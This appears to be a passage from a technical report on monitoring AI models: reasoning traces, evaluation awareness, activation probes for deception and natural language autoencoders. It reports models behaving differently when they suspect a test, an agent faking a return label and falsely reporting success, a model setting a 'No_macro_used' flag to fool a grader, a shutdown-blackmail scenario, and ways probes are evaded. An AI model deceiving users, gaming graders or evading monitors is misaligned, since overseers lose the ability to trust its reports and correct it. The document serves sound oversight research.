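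Such a model would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, because it would need to reason through the plan in writing. But developers would no longer get early warning from passing remarks about its goals in runs where nothing went wrong.

Anthropic's errors affected a larger share of training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 had already suffered a smaller fault of the same kind near the end of its training. The 8 per cent figure does not show how much the reasoning changed. Redwood mainly criticises Anthropic for not fixing its procedures after the earlier fault. It also warns that such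 accidents are not the only threat, because developers sometimes train new models on the output of old ones, which may pass on any habit of leaving things out.

Anyone who stores reasoning should block the programs that compute rewards from accessing the archive, and should log which graders received which text. Without that log, a developer has to work out afterwards which graders received the reasoning, as OpenAI did.

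### Reasoning about being tested

Models increasingly write that they suspect they are being tested. In an evaluation by Apollo Research, Astra did so in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

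A common worry is that models behave better when they think someone is checking, and a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo supports this. The researchers edited the models' reasoning to remove or add statements about being tested. Covert actions became more common when they removed these statements and less common when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, the results are evidence that these statements affect the models' behavior.

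A study that OpenAI published on 3 November 2026 found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a test called Respecting Warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the test, an agent meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and passes if it does not try to get around it. Depending on the model, 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs contained a statement that this was an evaluation, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. All six models respected the barrier less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

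The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack to ignore. The overall rate was 46.1 per cent. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test and real cases is approximate and that six models are a small sample. Comparing runs by the models' guesses also gives weaker evidence than the 2025 experiment, because nobody assigned the guesses and the runs with wrong guesses may have differed in other ways. Still, an analyst should record both whether a model recognised a test and what it thought the test measured.

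In its system card, OpenAI defines *metagaming* as a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming* when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. To find such cases, OpenAI has another model read the chains of thought, but it acknowledges that this cannot establish what caused the behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that researchers still have a chance to study the problem directly in current models.

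A model's statement that a scenario is fake does not excuse what it does there. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicions had influenced its simulated attacks on outside targets. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had written that parts of a real environment were simulated and then exceeded their permitted scope.

Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 per cent when tasks on which either model had written about being tested were excluded, which suggests that stated awareness does not explain the improvement. But models may also recognise a test without writing so, and researchers need activations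 to look for this unstated awareness. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may do this more often than researchers can detect.

### What developers could disclose

Outsiders cannot judge a reasoning trace without knowing how monitorable the model is and how its developer trained it. Davies and Bearman want developers to give third parties access to chains of thought and to publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning. They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed all four, but each had been reported by at least one of the companies, which makes it hard to argue that any single indicator is impractical.

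The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, a body for companies that build leading models, shows some agreement within the industry. The forum recommends publishing monitorability results and, other things being equal, not training reasoning to "look nice". It does not recommend showing raw reasoning to the public, because developers might feel pressure to clean it up. The forum and Korbak and colleagues both want monitorability scores to guide developers' decisions. The forum gives the example of rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might use an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training.

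### Checklist for citing a reasoning trace

1. Identify the model version, run and step, and quote the raw reasoning with enough of the surrounding text to make its context clear.
2. Confirm that the passage comes before the action it is supposed to explain.
3. Compare it with the tool calls and their results. If they conflict, rely on the actions.
4. Claim only that the model wrote the passage, unless altering or removing it changed the outcome. In that case, report how many reruns there were.
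5. If the argument depends on something being absent from the text, show that the model cannot do the task with its reasoning switched off or cut short.
6. Report anything in the prompt that mentioned monitoring or told the model how to reason, and give its controllability at that length of text if the developer has published it.
7. Say whether any grader read the model's reasoning during training, or that the developer has not disclosed this.
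8. Report how often the model wrote that it was in a test and what it thought the test measured. Do not treat silence as proof that it was unaware.
9. If another model read the transcripts, give its misses and false alarms on a sample that people checked by hand, both with and without the reasoning, and say whether the two models come from the same family.

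## Training and checking classifiers on activations

Analysts can train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations to look for information that doesn't appear in its written output. Fitting a probe is quick, but it is harder to choose the training examples and then check whether the probe has learned the intended property or something correlated with it in those examples.

### From a definition to labelled examples

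The analyst starts with a definition that different people would apply in the same way. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, ran nine models on everyday tasks in simulated apps and looked for deceptive reports to the user. They count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user by contradicting, hiding or playing down something the agent had already seen or done. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing what the agent intended. In one run that counts as deceptive, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. An honest report of the failure would not have counted as deceptive.

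The analyst then needs examples with and without the property that are otherwise as similar as possible, because the probe will use any difference that separates the two groups. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used in 2025. The model reads the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the wording is the same, any difference in the statement's activations must come from the instruction. The team also discards the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot simply learn whether a statement is true.

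In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to find conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o for examples, it relied too much on a few telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write requests for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each request from 1 to 10, and the team dropped requests with ratings of 4 to 7 or low confidence. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

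Some of the data must be set aside for testing. If variants of one scenario end up in both the training and the test set, the probe can score well just by recognising the scenario. All variants of a scenario should therefore go in the same set, and the final test should use situations that the training data lacks. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes did much worse on data unlike their training data. When they trained and tested probes on different parts of the same deception dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine datasets out of ten (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained only on simple factual statements averaged 0.689 on the same ten.

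### Computing the score

The analyst has to combine, or *pool*, the tokens' vectors into a single score for the text. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, set out the simplest version, which averages the vectors $h_t$ of all $T$ tokens and passes the result through a linear classifier:

$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

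The probe learns only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, with $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1.2, 0.4, -0.6)$ and $b = -1$. Then $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.7 and $p$ is about 0.67.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the average loss over $I$ examples as small as possible. With $y_i = 1$ for examples that have the property and 0 for the others, the loss is

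$$L = -\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.40 if the text has the property and 1.10 if it does not. A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, often more than there are training examples. A linear probe can then usually separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Analysts therefore add a penalty for large weights and disregard the score on the training data.

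Averaging over tokens works when the evidence runs through the whole text, but it can hide a short passage in a long one. Twenty tokens, for example, make up only about 0.002 per cent of a 900,000-token average. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts.

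Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead causes false alarms, because a text that long is likely to contain some harmless token that scores high. One such probe raised false alarms on 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. The team chose a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest window. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

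McKenzie and colleagues found that averages over all tokens worked best for high-stakes conversations, where the whole context matters. Using only the last token consistently did poorly.

### Setting the threshold

An operator should choose the threshold, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm, on data separate from both the training and the test set. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. The first weight is so high because nearly all prompts are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many users.

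AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the few thresholds an operator could accept. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims in agents' reports, and its AUROC was 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of honest runs, the probe detected 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs. When it allowed them on 1 per cent, the probe detected only 18.9 per cent. These percentages match 21 and 7 out of 37, so the test may have included only 37 deceptive runs, and the exact rates are uncertain.

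### How deception probes perform in new situations

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the Apollo probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on role-played lies. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) applied a probe to three unfamiliar settings, two about insider trading and one about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Kumar (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models, using questions that a system prompt told the model to answer honestly or falsely, and then tested the probes on answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe.

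| Study | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Role-played lies | 0.963 (86.7% detected at 1% false alarms) |
| *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* | Insider trading, two settings | 0.874 and 0.706 |
| Same | Sandbagging | 0.606 |
| Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Ten deception datasets, standard probe | 0.689 on average |
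| Kumar, Gemma 3 27B | Same kind of data as in training | 1.000 |
| Same | Answers against the model's apparent beliefs | 0.147 |

An AUROC of 0.147 is far worse than guessing and means that the probe usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than deceptive ones. Kumar tried reading a layer better suited to the new data, but this did not help.

The activations often contain the information a probe needs, even when the probe fails. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, probes trained directly on the three new settings scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The original probe had learned a direction in the activations that separated honest from deceptive answers in its training data but worked less well elsewhere.

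Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should train a probe for the specific kind of deception they are worried about. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7 per cent. The best single probe raised the average score on the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they chose those probes after seeing the results, so this figure is an upper limit. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could get close to it if they knew the type of deception in advance. Developers often won't know the type, and a set of specialised probes can still miss one that nobody anticipated.

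Probe accuracy may also depend on the size of the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models above 7 billion, and above 90 per cent on their reasoning versions. However, Kumar's probe scored 0.999 on a 1-billion-parameter model. His honest and deceptive examples came from different system prompts, and that difference is probably easier to detect than deception in an argument.

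### Why rare cases produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a developer monitors a million conversation turns, of which 100 contain the behaviour it is looking for. The probe detects 90 per cent of these and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the other 999,900. It therefore finds 90 true cases and raises 9,999 false alarms. Precision (the share of alarms that are real) is only 0.9 per cent. If $\pi$ is the share of turns with the behaviour, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

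$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A second reviewer, such as a language model that reads the flagged turns, can raise the precision. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true cases and 1 per cent of the false alarms:

| | True cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second reviewer | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The reviewer reads only about 1 per cent of the traffic, and people then check about 181 turns instead of 10,089. This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the probe's. If the same alarming words mislead both, so that the reviewer keeps 10 per cent of the false alarms, precision falls to about 7.5 per cent.

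To get similar precision from the probe alone, the developer would have to cut its false alarm rate to roughly 0.01 per cent without losing detections. Confirming such a low rate takes a large test. If a probe raises no false alarms on 30,000 harmless examples, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.01 per cent.

The developer should also check a random sample of turns that the probe did not flag, because reviewing alarms shows how many are false but not how much the probe misses. Suppose the behaviour also takes a second form that the probe never flags, and that this form occurs in 5,000 of the million turns. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged turns would contain about five examples of it.

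A sample of that size would probably not include any of the ten cases the probe missed in the original example, so finding no cases is only weak evidence that the probe missed none. If 3,000 unflagged turns contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or nearly 1,000 turns in the million. The developer can find more misses by sampling heavily just below the threshold, but should also sample the lowest scores, because the probe may score some forms of the behaviour very low.

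### Probes and language-model reviewers

A language model can also review every conversation directly. McKenzie and colleagues compared the two approaches on six datasets, including medical records and mental health posts. Their best probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models. With false alarms on 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, it detected 43 per cent of high-stakes ones, while the best language model detected 55 per cent. The probe needed about a million times less computation, because the model had already computed the activations while answering. (Copying the activations out of a busy inference engine takes some extra time, which this comparison leaves out.)

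Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used significantly raised its score, and with more examples it scored higher than the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the language models the same extra training, which might have improved their scores too.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their probes with Gemini models that read the prompt and judged whether it was an attack. The table gives the error rates for a simple probe, the probe the team selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

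| Test prompts | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
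| Published jailbreak methods | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted error over all tests** | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as Flash overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. The two made different mistakes, so they are useful together. When the probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the uncertain 8 per cent, the error was lower than for either alone. Some combinations beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

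Google has since used this work to deploy probes for cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic researchers have also developed probes to block misuse. Kramár and colleagues credit a 2025 Anthropic study with showing that a probe followed by a language model keeps most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone. Anthropic's 2026 system Constitutional Classifiers++, which its developers describe as production-grade, reads activations from every layer.

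These systems monitor for misuse by users, for which developers can collect many examples. A model's own deception is harder to monitor for because confirmed real cases are scarce. Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on prompts, so their results don't show how well a probe would detect a model going wrong partway through a long task.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues save computation without a second model. They add terms to the linear probe that capture how numbers in the activation vary together, and compute these terms only when the score without them is close to 0.5. On harmful prompts, this method matched the full classifier while using little more computation than a linear probe.

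### Learning the topic or the wording

A probe may learn a topic more easily than a behaviour. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a detector trained on hate speech that also flags harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. They train a classifier to recognise narrower elements, such as creating content or telling someone to click a link, and combine these using explicit rules. A rule against phishing fires only if the model is writing content for a user and the text tells someone to click, grant access or give personal information. Reviewers can also see which elements triggered the rule, which they could not learn from a single score.

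Individual words can also mislead a probe. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they removed "emergency". Phrases like "responsible money laundering" could make a dangerous request look safe. Placing a request for help with harassment after one for a holiday itinerary could have the same effect.

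Kumar tested the probes on answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the standard probe did no better than chance. He then added four of the styles to the training data, and the new probes averaged 0.983 on the other four. The original failure therefore came mostly from narrow training data, which is encouraging for developers who can predict how their data will vary, but less so when someone is trying to evade the probe. Kumar cites studies in which adding a specially chosen string of text to the prompt cut a probe's detection rate to almost zero. In another study, training a model against a probe reduced the probe's performance to chance while the model's outputs stayed deceptive.

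### Labels that describe something else

A probe can reproduce its labels perfectly and still not detect the intended property. In 29 to 41 per cent of the examples labelled deceptive in Kumar's data, the system prompt instructed the model to lie, but it answered correctly. The probe scored these examples almost exactly like real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. It had learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which Kumar acknowledges may or may not amount to detecting an intention. Most deception probes rely on such instructions, so high scores are weak evidence that a probe would detect a model that deceives without being told to.

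Analysts can find such mismatches by testing the classifier on cases where the label and the property differ. For deception, these include models that disobey an instruction to lie, honest mistakes, and fiction. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception probes often flagged stories and role-play. Such a probe may still be useful for finding transcripts to read, but its flags aren't evidence of deception.

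A probe trained on a language model's labels may also learn that model's biases. McKenzie and colleagues note that their probe may have learned GPT-4o's standard for high stakes, although people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which reports were deceptive, wrote extra training examples for the rarer types and was one of the nine models tested. It judged each run three times, which reduces random error but cannot remove a bias that recurs in every round.

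### When the model changes

Developers update their models often, but a probe is trained on the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

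Quantisation, which stores a model with fewer bits per number, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of 840 tests. Fine-tuning, which changes what the model has learned, did so in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, depending on the method. In 13.75 per cent, the AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57 per cent of the tests for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8 per cent of those for unsafe requests. Small drops in AUROC can also matter. The harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024, but their detection rate at a 1 per cent false alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

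In most cases, the information was still in the activations but had moved. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also found a cheaper repair that needs no labels. The analyst runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map $A$ that turns the new activations $h'$ into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then reads the mapped activations:

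$$p = \sigma(w \cdot A h' + b)$$

In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, so some repaired probes may still have been worse than they were originally. The personal-information probes recovered almost completely, to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes perform worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models correctly.

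If the map had failed, Duan would have tried recalibrating the scores, then fitting a new probe to a few labelled examples, and finally retraining on the full labelled data. To use the map, a developer has to keep the old checkpoint or its activations on a fixed set of prompts. The developer still has to test the repaired probe on labelled examples, because an update may also have changed how the behaviour appears.

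Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation. He also used information available before an update to predict which probes would fail, which helps when there is time to test only some of them. The study covers only two models, and the predictions worked less well across models than on new kinds of update. Probes on a much larger model may also fail after updates, but the study's failure rates are not a reliable estimate of how often.

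### What the original activations add

Outside investigators may have a transcript but no access to the model that wrote it. They can run the text through a different model and train a probe on that model's activations. Zhang and colleagues did this with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and got the AUROC of 0.979 for false claims. But their labels came from evidence in the transcripts, so a careful reader could in principle have found everything the probe needed in the text.

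Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether a monitor could predict if a model that followed a hint would have answered differently without it. The transcript alone can't show this, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. They gave four models anecdotes from online forums, added a hint about the user's own view, and asked whether the poster was in the wrong. The models answered with a single token and no written reasoning. The team learned the correct predictions by running each question without the hint. In a second task, the models reviewed changes to computer code that contained a hidden instruction to approve them.

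Each monitor was a set of small additions to the model's weights that were active only after the conversation ended. It could use the whole conversation, unlike a linear probe that reads one layer. The team trained one monitor on the original activations and three on activations from the same model reading an altered version of the conversation. The results below are for Qwen3-14B on the forum anecdotes.

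| What the monitor could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 |
| Same words, packed into a single message | 0.95 |
| Same words, after a note that this is a replay | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 |
| Only the log-probabilities of the two possible answers | 0.92 |
| The model's own reply when asked, without training | 0.64 |

The original activations gave the best average result for every model and task, but never beat the strongest alternative by more than 0.014. Their advantage was often larger when rewording the question changed the answer the model gave without a hint. In those cases, the exact wording had influenced the model, so a monitor that saw different wording had less relevant information. The log-probabilities, which take up almost no storage, did nearly as well overall but much worse on these cases.

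All these alternatives used the model that had given the answers, so they do not show how well a different model would do. Oldfield, Im and colleagues cite mixed evidence on that. In one earlier study, some models explained their own activations better than other models could, but more recent studies found no consistent advantage for methods that use activations over methods that read only the text. For an investigator who has the original model, recomputing the activations appears to be enough. The team rebuilt activations by replaying the saved tokens, and monitors trained on the rebuilt activations performed almost the same as those trained on activations from the live run.

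## Translating activations into words

A probe detects only the property that its training examples describe. When nobody knows why a model did something odd, an analyst needs to describe its activations without labelled examples. Several methods do this for stored or recomputed activations. The early ones return lists of words or features, and the newest return whole sentences, which are easier to read but harder to check.

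### Reading a layer through the vocabulary

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens*, the oldest of these methods, in 2020. The analyst treats a middle layer's vector as if it came from the last layer, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. With the Dallas prompt, for example, an analyst could look for the layer at which "Austin" first gets the highest score.

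This assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true of late layers but not of early ones. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a correction, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to the vector at token $t$ alters the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones, $t'$. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

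$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words that an activation tends to make the model output at some point, even if the model never outputs them in this text.

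In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It also returns words without showing how they relate. During some safety tests it returned "fake" and "fictional", which could mean that the model suspected it was being tested or only that it was reading an invented story.

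### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder uses a dictionary learned from the activations themselves. Networks seem to represent more concepts than a vector has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number takes part in many of them. The autoencoder tries to separate them. In the basic version, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

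$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the features' directions are at right angles. Dropping a feature of strength 2 adds 4 to the first term and saves only 0.2 on the second, so training keeps it. Dropping a feature of strength 0.04 adds 0.0016 and saves 0.004, so training removes it. A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, with only a few dozen active at any token.

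Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this loss does not reward features for being readable. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common. A common way to score the label is to have a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in other text. A label can pass this test by describing something that only accompanies the real cause of the activation. A feature for legal threats might get the label "formal letters", and the mistake would go unnoticed until the test included a legal threat in an informal text message.

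Once the features have labels, an analyst can search a whole archive for them. If 50 features are active at a token, storing their ID numbers and strengths takes about 300 bytes, compared with 8,192 for the raw vector in a model of Gaperon's size. The analyst can then list every transcript in which a feature exceeds some strength, but must also read the passages around it, because the label is only a guess about what the feature responds to.

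The same dictionary can help to compare two checkpoints. The analyst runs identical texts through both, computes each feature's average strength and sorts the features by the difference:

$$d_i = \bar{f}_i^{\text{new}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{old}}$$

The checkpoints must be compared on identical texts, since otherwise their features may differ only because the texts cover different topics. With 65,000 features, a significance threshold of 1 per cent would produce about 650 differences by chance, so the analyst should confirm the largest differences on a second set of texts.

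A feature may also seem to weaken because fine-tuning has moved the information to a different direction, as it did with Duan's probes. And if training introduced something new, a dictionary built on the old checkpoint may have no feature for it. Higher reconstruction error on the new checkpoint is a warning sign of both problems. Some researchers avoid them by training one dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, on both checkpoints together.

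### How a natural language autoencoder works

A dictionary of features can express only combinations of those features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* describes an activation in text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

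1. The researchers choose one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and collect its activations on a large body of text.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the software inserts the activation where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one, reads these passages. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its final activation into an estimate of the original.
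4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring the estimate closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

If $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ the reconstructed activation, both copies are working to reduce the same loss. The researchers report it as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

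$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. A penalty for departing from the initial style keeps the descriptions readable. Because of the initial training, the way the descriptions refer to the model's thoughts comes partly from Opus's guesses.

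During the pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the method found reasoning that the model had not written down. In one training run, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to true. The Decoder quotes descriptions of this variable, including "possibly to cheat detection". An analyst could have caught the false statement by reading the code, but the descriptions also suggested that it was intended for a grader.

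Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried describing the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations instead. Averaging helped when a model was inventing a record over a whole passage, as long as the averaged span was no longer than the passage, but it hurt when the information was concentrated at one point, such as a secret word that showed mostly at the start of the reply.

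The method can also compare checkpoints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and its original, subtracted one activation from the other and had the verbalizer describe the difference. They tested 20 versions of each of four models, with each version trained to conceal a different secret word, and recovered most of the words. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the comparison worked before the fine-tuned model had written anything. On models that had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow training, the method did better than a baseline that ignored the activations, but worse than the best existing methods.

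### Unstated evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, looking for signs that it recognised it was being tested without saying so. They chose 50 random tokens from each response, described the activation at each one in words, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description did.

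By this measure, recognition exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was in a test. Stated recognition exceeded 5 per cent only in a scenario that tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In that scenario, the activation measure was lower than stated recognition, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens rarely fell near where the model stated its suspicion.

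The 5 per cent line is based on 50 transcripts of real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate in ordinary use could be several percentage points higher. The one-in-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the rule would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent, but that sample is too small to rule out such an error rate. Results just above the line are therefore weak evidence.

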